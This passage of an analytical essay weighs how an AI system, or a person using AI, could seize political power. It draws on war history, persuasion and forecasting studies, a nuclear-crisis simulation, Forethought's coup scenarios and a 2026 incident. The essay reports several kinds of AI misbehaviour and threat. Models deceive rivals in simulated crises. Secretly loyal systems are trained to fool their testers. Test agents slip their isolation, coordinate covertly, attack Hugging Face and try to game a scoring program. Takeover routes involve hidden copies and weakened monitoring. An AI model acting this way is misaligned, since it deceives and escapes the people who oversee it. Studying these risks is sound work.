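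Davis also accused Bostrom of assuming that great intelligence would bring "virtual omnipotence", so that a machine could easily outsmart eight billion people who objected to being enslaved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, pointed out in its reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, that Bostrom never claimed omnipotence. Humans are not omnipotent either, but they have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, and an AI would need only a similar advantage over humans. This answers the charge of omnipotence but does not show that an AI would have such an advantage.

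Part of the dispute is about definitions. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so a machine with a superpower in strategy would by definition outwit everyone else. MIRI likewise suggests using "intelligence" for the kind of power that does not depend on an agent's physical strength or particular surroundings. Davis's objection fails almost automatically under that definition, but how much of this power better thinking would produce is still an open question.

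### What speed can shorten

Davis wrote that "all that running faster does is to save you time". If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do all the same things in ten times the time. MIRI answered that saving time is what Bostrom was worried about. He thought a millionfold speedup over the human brain was physically possible. At that speed, an AI could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour.

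MIRI is right that speed matters in a contest. A general who needs ten days to plan what his enemy can plan in one will probably lose, even if his plans are just as good. But most projects also include steps that faster thinking does not shorten. Suppose a project needs $C$ years of thinking and $W$ years of waiting for experiments, construction and other people. If the thinking becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project takes

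$$T = \frac{C}{s} + W$$

Suppose an imaginary project takes ten years, with four spent thinking and six spent on steps that faster thinking can't shorten. Thinking ten times as fast would cut the total to 6.4 years, and thinking a million times as fast would cut it to six years and about two minutes. In a footnote, MIRI concedes that if a discovery required a massive particle accelerator, the resources to build one might limit an AI more than its thinking speed.

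Much of Fodor's later critique of takeover scenarios rests on delays of this kind. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Fodor argues that an AI that designed a lethal bacterium would have to test it on living things, because it would lack the data and computing power to simulate everything. He also doubts that more thinkers mean faster science. He claims that the number of papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years (which seems high) without any obvious acceleration in progress.

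But his examples of slow engineering are mostly peacetime projects. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years, with more than 100,000 workers and a government that provided whatever its leaders asked for. A large project can therefore take less than fifteen years, although one of that size would be hard for an AI to hide.

A reader argued in the comments that intelligence can partly replace experiments. People who compete to finish a video game as fast as possible are much quicker than good players because they know exactly what to do. Similarly, an AI could choose the few experiments that would rule out the most hypotheses. If the reader is right, $W$ in the formula would fall as well. The project would take three years if better planning halved the waiting, and about seven months if it removed nine tenths of it.

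The reader also noted that an AI might need only one advanced technology to work this way. If each of ten candidates independently had a one in ten chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 65 percent. But the chances are probably not independent, because a shortage of data or equipment that blocked one technology might block most of the others too. The reader expected the step from roughly human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots to take between a day and five years. Fodor thinks a functioning nanofactory alone would take years, so the two disagree mainly about the fast end of that range.

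### France, May 1940

Even a strategist with unlimited time to think can lose to an opponent who does something unexpected. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) argues that leaders who outwitted a rival of similar strength typically took risks without anyone being able to know in advance whether they were wise. His main example is the German conquest of France.

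On 10 May 1940 Germany invaded the Netherlands and Belgium. French and British commanders expected the main attack there and sent many of their best mobile forces north to meet it. Seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions were instead driving through the Ardennes, a hilly forest with few good roads, where their columns formed enormous traffic jams. The divisions began crossing the river Meuse on 13 May, around Sedan and farther north, and reached the English Channel on 20 May, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

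The plan could have failed in its first days. Allied pilots saw the columns, but their commanders did not realise in time that this was the main attack. Weisiger notes that if they had understood sooner and moved forces toward the Ardennes, they might have encircled the German army. Germany had also adopted the plan partly by accident. Its earlier plan was closer to what the Allies expected, but in January a German aircraft carrying some of that plan's documents had come down in Belgium.

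Weisiger thinks that an AI might have found the best available gamble, but that it would still have been a gamble. A simple game shows why. Suppose each side must choose one of two places, and Germany's chances of winning are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Allied reserves in the north | Allied reserves behind the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|
| Main attack in the north | 30% | 70% |
| Main attack through the Ardennes | 90% | 10% |

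In this game, if the Allies toss a coin to decide where to put their reserves, Germany wins half the time wherever it attacks. Even an infinitely intelligent German general could do no better by thinking alone. But if a spy tells him how the coin landed, he can always attack the weaker place, and his chance of winning rises to 80 percent.

The real Allies had good reasons to expect an attack in the north, so their choice was more predictable than a coin toss. People are generally bad at behaving randomly, so an AI might find patterns in an opponent's decisions that the opponent had not noticed. A new weapon would change the percentages themselves. Weisiger's argument therefore limits what an AI could win from a rival of similar strength that is competent and unpredictable, but it is less useful for judging how often real rivals are both.

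Anyone who wants to dominate the world would also have to win many gambles. An actor who needs five wins in a row and has an 80 percent chance each time will get all five about one time in three. If each chance rises to 95 percent, the chance of winning all five rises to 77 percent, so better judgement can matter a lot. The ability to survive a loss can matter a lot too. Hitler won his gamble on France, then lost a larger one in the Soviet Union.

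Weisiger thinks hacking is the area where an AI would be most likely to far outperform people, but he also thinks governments can protect critical systems by disconnecting them from outside networks. This protection is imperfect, since the Stuxnet virus damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. He also expects nuclear weapons to deter attacks on the core interests of the states that have them, because the weapons are easier to hide than to find and a single one that got through could do intolerable damage.

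### What better thinking has to wait for

Political skills differ in how much they depend on thinking. The division below is a rough judgement.

| Task | What better thinking can improve | What it may still have to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a speech | Nearly all of the text | People willing to listen |
| Predicting a war | The use of existing evidence | Facts that leaders keep secret or have not yet decided |
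| Recruiting a colonel for a coup | The choice of colonel and of what to tell him | His trust |
| Finding a tax that a new province will tolerate | The design of the tax | Months of seeing how people react |
| Building a new missile | The design | Materials, factories and test flights |

Trust may be the hardest of these to speed up, because people often judge someone by how he behaved when he could have betrayed them. Fodor points out that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won followers largely through personal presence and past successes. He doubts that an AI could inspire the same loyalty through text or video. An AI that used a human front man would depend on him. If it relied on bribes, governments could freeze its money.

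A reader answered that many people have ruled through someone else without holding an official title. As an example of the kind of person who might follow an AI, the reader mentioned Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient. An army would require far more followers than one engineer. Fodor had also asked how an AI would learn to manipulate people. The reader answered that it would read the whole internet and chat with millions of people, and the evidence since then supports that answer.

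### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI, without being told which, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again.

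The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a later experiment, 43 of them returned and practised with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
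|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to the persuasive AI supported it afterward, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

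The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This bears on Davis's remark about speed, because a debater with ten times as long might have written just as much, but the other person would not have waited.

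The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment showed no detectable difference between the AI and the canvassers.

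The conditions in these studies were very different from those of a seizure of power. The participants had volunteered for paid studies, and changing their minds cost them at most a pound. A colonel who joins a coup risks prison or death, and he usually knows the people asking him. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and expects people to resist harder if they think they are reading AI propaganda. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive, but that evidence does not cover messages from a foreign conqueror.

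Persuasion at this level would be more useful in an election, because an AI can hold many conversations at once. A thousand canvassers working eight hours a day would need about a month to talk to a million people for 14 minutes each. An AI with enough computing power could talk to all of them in one evening, if they agreed to talk. A rival campaign could use the same AI, which would cancel part of the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models might then gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

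### Forecasting

An actor that has to gamble does better if it can estimate the odds. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting programs. In summer 2026, the ten professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
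|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Other comparisons give similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in past forecasting tournaments. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report by one system's developers, had already claimed parity on the same benchmark, but called the benchmark relatively easy. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, although he now works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

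An AI came third, behind two humans, in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns that luck has a large effect on such contests. AIs came first, second and fifth in the summer cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The best AI forecasters are about as good as the best human ones, and they have improved so quickly that they may soon be better. But even excellent forecasters cannot predict very far ahead. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, superforecasters predicted events 300 days away about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away, but their accuracy still fell as events became more distant. Adding more forecasters did not help the bots either. A team of all 274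 bots in the Metaculus contest scored −12.1, much worse than the ten best.

Tournament questions also have clear answers that the forecaster usually cannot influence. A ruler mostly needs to know what will happen if he does something, and he often has to find out by doing it. A forecast helps only someone who acts on it. Stalin received many warnings that Germany would attack in June 1941 but dismissed them.

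Forecasting can bring in money, which is a form of power. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at an AI forecasting firm turned 35 dollars into 1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The money doubled almost 16 times, or about once every two weeks. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI could earn. Another seven months at the same pace would bring the total to more than 100 billion dollars, almost certainly far more than everyone else on the exchange has at stake. A second firm's AI gained 6 percent on 100,000 dollars between June and September.

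### Diplomacy and nuclear crises

The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics than a forecasting tournament is. Seven players, each representing a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and are free to break their promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets ordinary language models play without special training. Larger models played best and smaller ones played adequately, which is some evidence that general ability helps with negotiation and betrayal. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to identify the tactics in players' messages, partly to find out how far AI negotiators still are from human ones.

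The board game Diplomacy has fixed rules, every player can see the whole board, and a player who betrays an ally can start the next game with a clean reputation. Real governments remember betrayals, and they can also impose sanctions or bring in a country that was not previously involved.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides analysed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

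The models deceived each other with some skill. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, then went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. It won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. This was partly because GPT-5.2, which had lost all four of its games without a deadline, became much more aggressive as the deadline approached.

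In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12, but it read GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but predicted that none would come. Payne concludes that the models often recognised the danger signs and still made the wrong forecast. The Allied commanders made much the same mistake in May 1940 with their pilots' reports from the Ardennes.

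Threats did not work very well either. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose one of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. If real AI advisers behaved like this, they might make compellence harder for everyone.

However, there were only 21 games, all between models. Payne had also given the models roles to play, including that of an unpredictable leader, and the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. None of the three models is among the strongest now. Their imaginary armies and officials also obeyed every order, apart from random accidents that made some actions more extreme than the model had intended, whereas a real leader's generals might refuse to launch a nuclear strike over a border dispute.

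## Would an AI need human supporters and subjects?

Real rulers, unlike the leaders in Payne's simulated crises, need supporters such as officers, judges and police to take and keep office. They also need subjects to grow food, repair power lines and pay taxes. An AI that could do these people's work, or a person who controlled such an AI, might avoid much of the delay that Hitler, Stalin and Chávez faced.

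### A coup without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a person or small group might illegitimately seize a state by using AI in place of human supporters. Their report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report assumes AI systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Nobody has robots like that yet.

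With such systems, a leader could replace the people who might refuse his orders. Forethought imagines a government that fears a war and rushes to buy robot soldiers. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. The South Korean commander who said Yoon had told him to drag legislators out of the National Assembly did not do it, but a robot might have obeyed.

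Suppose a coup needs twenty officers, and each has a 90 percent chance of going along, whatever the others do. The chance that all twenty go along is only about 12 percent. (The numbers are invented, and real officers watch one another, as Singh points out.) Twenty copies of one AI system would probably all make the same choice, so the plotter's chance would stay near 90 percent. But if the developers have trained the system well to refuse such orders, every copy refuses. Automating an army replaces thousands of separate decisions with one, which the developers largely make in advance.

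A plotter could also hide whom the systems obey. In Forethought's main example, the chief executive of an AI company replaces his engineers with AI systems that do whatever he says. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation builds the same loyalty into the next, and eventually the army buys robots that pass every safety test but will still obey him over the government. Unlike Yoon, this plotter would not have to win over any officers once the coup began.

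In 2025, nobody could easily have trained a hidden loyalty into an AI model without being noticed. It would have taken a lot of technical work, and the deception developers could train into a model was basic and easy to discover. Forethought expects hiding loyalties to get easier as AI systems take over the work of building AI, though people will also get better at detecting them.

A plotter with much better AI than anyone else might not need the army to buy his robots. He could hack into other people's robots, or have automated factories build weapons in secret. Today a private army takes so many people and so long to build that the government would notice. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to persuade all those people that it is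 at least acceptable.

Better AI could also help with a traditional coup. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers have come to rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it and use it to tell them all at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This might work better than seizing a radio station and broadcasting the same message, because officers trust the adviser, although those who checked with someone outside the system could find out that the message was false.

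| What the plotter has | Obstacle it would remove | What could still stop him |
|---|---|---|
| AI soldiers and officials openly loyal to him | People who refuse orders or warn others | Human units that remain, and legislators, courts or generals who block the change beforehand |
| AI systems secretly loyal to him | The need to recruit plotters without anyone finding out | Auditors who detect the loyalty, and an army that buys from several suppliers |
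| Much better AI than anyone else | Opponents with equally good planners, hackers and weapons | Rivals who catch up, and the time it takes to build anything physical |

### Armies, crowds and other governments

A plotter would not need to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But those forces often stayed out because soldiers did not want to shoot at one another. They might be less reluctant to shoot at robots, so a coup by robots could meet more armed resistance than one by human soldiers.

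Partial automation would also change how a ruler keeps power afterward. Suppose a country of 50 million people needs one police officer or soldier for every 200 inhabitants, or 250,000 in all. If machines let each of them do the work of ten, the ruler needs only 25,000. A billion dollars a year in bonuses then gives each of them 40,000 dollars instead of 4,000, which would buy a lot of loyalty. However, each deserter now takes ten times as much force with him. A ruler with a smaller winning coalition can therefore pay its members more, but has more to fear from each of them until machines can replace them all.

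Crowds and strikers would lose much of their influence if machines could do both the policing and the strikers' jobs. Until then, a government that nobody will work for would be in serious trouble, even if robots guarded it well. Rival institutions would also remain. 80,000 Hours stresses that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today, so an AI that seized one could still be far from controlling the rest. Other countries would still have their own armies and, in some cases, nuclear weapons.

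The generals and legislators who have to approve an automated army can also see that it would make them dispensable. In the example of the men with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, nobody would help remove a colleague if he himself would be removed next. Officers should oppose robots that answer only to the president for the same reason. They might agree anyway if a rival country were building robots too, because losing a war could seem a more immediate danger. Forethought expects this kind of pressure to drive much of the automation. It recommends that armies buy from several AI companies and that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup. It also admits that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on his way to seizing power.

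### Why a head of government may need much less

Someone who already runs a country may not need much of this machinery. An American president commands the armed forces, appoints the heads of the security agencies and has broad powers in an emergency. The general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party faces even weaker formal limits. Officials expect to obey both leaders and generally do. If AI suddenly became important to national security, the country's leader would naturally take charge of it, and few people would call that a coup.

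Each later step could look lawful, or at least legally arguable. A court might take a year to rule against one of them, too late to reverse it. Chávez took control of Venezuela in roughly this way, and AI could let a leader move faster by replacing officials who stall. So heads of government probably have the easiest route to an AI-enabled coup. A president also already commands an army, while a company that wanted to take over a country would have to build one without the government noticing.

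This route may still be difficult. Yoon was also a head of government, and his attempt lasted six hours. People obey a president because of his office, and many would stop if he tried to keep it unlawfully. A president can overcome this obstacle only if the AI systems arrive before his subordinates, judges and voters decide to stop him.

The same reasoning applies to an AI with aims of its own. It could try to deceive or persuade one person who already has an army instead of building its own, much as Pizarro ruled for months through Atahualpa. It would then depend on that person, who could lose an election, fall ill or start listening to someone else. Other officials would also have AI advisers, some of which might warn them.

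### From serving a plotter to replacing him

In an AI-enabled coup, a person decides to seize power and the AI does what that person wants, whereas in an AI takeover the AI pursues aims that nobody gave it. An AI can help with a coup without seeking power itself, so Thorstad's and Bales's arguments against expecting AI to seek power give no reason to think such a coup is less likely.

An attempt at a coup could lead to an AI takeover. To get rid of the officers and officials who could depose him, a plotter might give their jobs to AI systems, which could then depose him themselves. Forethought warns that if an AI has unintended aims that nobody has noticed, someone might use it to stage a coup that succeeds only until the AI takes power itself. It thinks people are less likely to stage a coup with an AI that is obviously pursuing unintended aims.

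Rulers have made this kind of mistake with human soldiers. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, built up a corps of slave soldiers called Mamluks. He bought them from far away, so they had no families in Egypt to compete for their loyalty. He died in November 1249, and by the following May the Mamluks had killed his son and successor. Mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt until 1517.

A person who tried to gain power through secretly loyal AI systems could help an AI with hidden aims, even if he failed. He would have to train the systems to deceive their testers, and he would have to weaken the monitoring that could expose his plan. An AI that was hiding something from him would benefit from both. Whether an AI would have aims of its own is a separate dispute, but the two dangers are more closely connected than they look. Some of the same safeguards, such as audits and logs that no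 executive can switch off, would help against both.

### Do copies of one AI trust each other?

An AI acting for itself would probably run as thousands of copies that would have to work together. Distrust does a lot of damage to human organisations, as it did to Qin's rivals and Stalin's army. Bostrom suggested that an AI might avoid this problem.

Copies of one model have had the same training, so they may well share values and find each other easy to predict. But their interests can still conflict, for example when each copy cares about finishing its own task and two of them need the same computer. Copies can also have different information, and they may not know whether a message really comes from another copy. Even if they trusted each other completely, they would still have to keep each other informed, and a group of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 pairs that might need to share information.

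The best evidence so far comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others, but some found a way to leave messages for each other, and a large group went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' messages and records (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

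About 1,200 agents used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents who had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined quickly. One agent acted as a sort of manager and sent about a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods. The agents also made up rules as they went along, such as using personal mailboxes, placing a "hold" to ask others to leave something alone, and signing messages digitally to prove who had written them.

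The agents seem to have had less trouble with free riders than human coalitions do. Many worked on projects that would help the group more than themselves, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own task. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents trying to live off the others' work. But some agents showed signs of self-interest. One promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours, and others had to press it to keep its word. Another proposed a risky experiment that many agents copied, but backed out when its own turn came, partly because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

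Coordination often failed in the same ways it does in human offices. Agents duplicated each other's work and ignored holds. One announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another accidentally impersonated a colleague and set off something it had not intended. At least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

By the end of the period the investigators covered, the agents had not reached their overall goal, a general way to cheat on the test. Hundreds of agents had spent days, and most of their effort, trying to get past an extra check that they expected the scoring program to make. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, and a cheat the agents had found within hours would have worked. A group of agents with the same training may be more likely to share a mistake like this, and less likely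 to include one that questions it.

This was a fairly easy test of trust, because a general cheat would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, so they had little reason to betray one another. A contest that only one of them could win would have been a harder test. The agents were also not quite a set of copies. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the investigation that most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model and roughly 5 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol. So we can't tell from this incident how much the agents cooperated because they were copies and how much because they had a common aim. It does show that more than a thousand agents can organise themselves within days without anyone asking them to, which plotters in a human army could hardly do.

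In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. In the takeover she has in mind, agents first keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. They then bring newer and more capable models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring. They gain control of the company as it hands over more of its work, and by then governments and armies may depend on its systems.

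The percentage is an impression, not a measurement, and the remaining steps may be much harder than the ones the agents have already managed. The agents were trying to fool a scoring program and mostly made no effort to hide from people. The route is still interesting because it needs hardly any human supporters. It does need people to keep doing their ordinary jobs, since for most of it, others build the data centres and pay for the electricity.

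### Electricity, chips, repairs and robots

A conqueror who killed all his subjects would soon run out of food. An AI needs no food, but it would stop running if the people who supply its power and hardware stopped working. Cotra calls an AI "self-sufficient" if it no longer depends on people this way. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes AI systems that have their own factories, mines, chip plants and robots, and could keep growing in number even if a plague killed every human.

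Electricity is the most urgent need. Many data centres keep only enough diesel to run for a day or two without the grid, and grids need constant work by electricians and utility crews. The American energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). In an earlier Fortune article (2026), Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that the data-centre boom is turning into an energy crisis, which is really a labour crisis. An AI that lost these workers' cooperation might have only days to replace them.

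Data centres need few people once they are running. A typical one supports fewer than 200 local jobs, according to a US Chamber of Commerce figure in Fortune (2026), although building it takes many more. Companies would like to need even fewer, and Meta is testing robots in Iowa and Ohio that plug in cables, restart servers and inspect equipment. The robots still need human supervision, and Techstrong IT reports that speed, battery life and cluttered surroundings limit them. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*, Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. The head of a robotics company said that she had seen many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution". Without repairs, a data centre would probably deteriorate over weeks or months.

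Chips are the hardest thing for an AI to make but the least urgent to replace. The most advanced ones require machines that a single Dutch company, ASML, assembles from parts made by thousands of suppliers. An AI could not quickly copy that network, but it could run on its existing chips for a long time. At an invented failure rate of 10 percent a year, with no new chips being made, 59 percent would still work after five years and 35 percent after ten. The AI's computing power would shrink, though, while people who still had chip factories could make more chips.

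All of this work is physical, so how much an AI would need people depends largely on robots. Fortune reports that widespread commercial use of humanoid robots is expected between 2027 and 2029, but that building the robots and their factories takes years and a great deal of money. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour now and could cost less than $1 an hour once companies mass-produce them.

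Kokotajlo expects much faster progress once AI is superintelligent. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of his views, describes AI systems that create a robot economy in months, partly by converting car factories. The world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year and has about 3.6 billion workers. If the factories made one robot in place of each vehicle, they would need 40 years to make one robot per worker. A robot is much smaller than a car, so if they could make ten in place of each vehicle, they would need four years. But an AI would need far fewer than 3.6 billion robots, because it would have no use for most farms, schools or hospitals.

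The conversion would take time. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and was making about one bomber an hour by 1944, during a war and with the government's full support. An AI might well be quicker, but it would start with human workers in the factories, who would have to agree to build their replacements.

No AI in 2026 is close to managing without people, and estimates of when AI could become self-sufficient differ by decades. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks it is plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in Asterisk, thinks it could take 50 years or longer, according to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*. He points to robotics and self-driving cars, which have improved more slowly than people expected. These examples are good evidence about progress by human engineers, but weaker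 evidence about what much more capable AI engineers could do.

### What people could demand in return

As long as an AI needs human workers, they have something to bargain with. Suppose people and an AI can produce 1,000 units together, while people could produce 300 on their own and the AI 100. Cooperation then adds 600. If the two sides split that gain equally, people end up with 600 units and the AI with 400. Now suppose better robots let the AI produce 650 on its own. Cooperation adds only 50, and people get 325. In general, if the joint output is $T$ and the two sides could produce $h$ and $a$ alone, people receive

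$$h + \frac{T-h-a}{2}$$

so every two units that the AI learns to produce without them cost them one. (The numbers are invented, and an equal split is only one possible bargain.) Even the 300 is safe only if the AI leaves people their land and tools.

AI companies' suppliers already benefit from this kind of dependence. Goldman Sachs Alternatives, an investment firm, estimates in the Fortune article that chip designers, memory makers and chip factories take roughly 90 percent of AI's profits. Governments depend on their citizens in a similar way. 80,000 Hours argues that democratic governments have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and content, because they then work better, pay more taxes and are less likely to rebel. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would lose that reason, much as some oil-rich states largely ignore their citizens' wishes.

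Being needed gives people power over a ruler only if they can refuse to work. After the Black Death, landlords all over Europe were short of workers. Wages rose and serfdom faded in much of western Europe, but in much of eastern Europe, landlords who needed labour just as badly eventually bound peasants more tightly to the land. An AI with a reliable police force might also use coercion. Skilled work is harder to extract by force, because a frightened technician can do a repair badly in ways that are hard to detect. But an AI could watch every technician all day, which no landlord could do.

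Workers would also have to act together. The staff of a data centre with 200 employees could easily organise a strike, but the owner could just as easily pay them all extremely well. If one data centre closed, the AI could move its work to one in another country. A strike that threatened the AI would have to include grid operators or chip makers in several places. Each group would be tempted to stay at work and let the others take the risk, just as states facing a conqueror often leave others to resist.

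Dependence on human labour is a good reason to think an AI could not kill everyone next year, but a weaker reason to think it could not rule. Stalin depended completely on Soviet workers and farmers, and few of them had any say in what he did. Workers also could not use this dependence to bargain with an AI they did not know about. An electrician who repairs a substation usually doesn't know who is using the power, and she will keep repairing it as long as somebody pays for the work.

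## Could an AI-run project outgrow its rivals before they acted?

An AI project that could pay for its own electricity, chips and repairs would still start out very small compared with the rest of the world. Suppose it has 0.1 percent of the world's resources and multiplies them by $G$ each year, while everyone else's resources grow by 3 percent. Everyone else starts with 999 times as much, so the project draws level after

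$$t = \frac{\ln 999}{\ln (G/1.03)}$$

years. The table gives the results for three invented growth rates.

| Project's growth | From 0.1% of the world's resources to half | From 0.001% to half | From 10% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 10 years | 17 years | 3.3 years |
| Grows tenfold every year | 3 years | 5 years | 12 months |
| Doubles every month | 10 months | 17 months | 3 months |

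Starting at a hundredth of the size delays the project much less than one might expect. The last column matters most to its rivals. If they ignore the project until it has a tenth of the world's resources, they have over three years to stop it in the first row and about three months in the last row.

The formula rests on the strong assumption that the project keeps up its pace while its resources grow more than a thousandfold. A project that buys its chips cannot keep doubling their number every month unless the chip factories' output grows about as fast.

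### A billion dollars against the world economy

Inventors seldom try to use a new technology to outgrow the rest of the world, because they usually earn more by letting other people use it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group guide. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

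In the comments he added that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. A billion dollars times 10,000 is $10 trillion, about an eighth of what the world produced in 2014. A 1,000-fold gain would be $1 trillion, less than the world's armed forces spent that year.

Another commenter objected that a project might only need to be stronger than the armies, or could steal what others produced. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the rest of the world's. The first part of his reply now looks weaker, because AI agents have proved good at breaking into computers, including Hugging Face's. The second part still seems right for a project whose data centres the police can reach.

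Christiano thought a small company could still become dominant if a resource it held, such as AI research capacity, suddenly became far more important than everything else. Its share of the world's resources could then jump from 0.01 percent to 90 percent. He considered this fairly unlikely, partly because the change would have to surprise investors, who would otherwise buy up the resource first.

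Such a change also can't raise a company's share of all resources above its share of the resource that has become valuable. Suppose AI chips make up 1 percent of the value of everything, and a company owns a tenth of the chips and nothing else. It has 0.1 percent of the total. If chips rise to 90 percent of the total, the company has 9 percent. To reach 90 percent, it would need practically all the chips, or a secret that nobody else could copy.

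### Growth at AI companies in 2026

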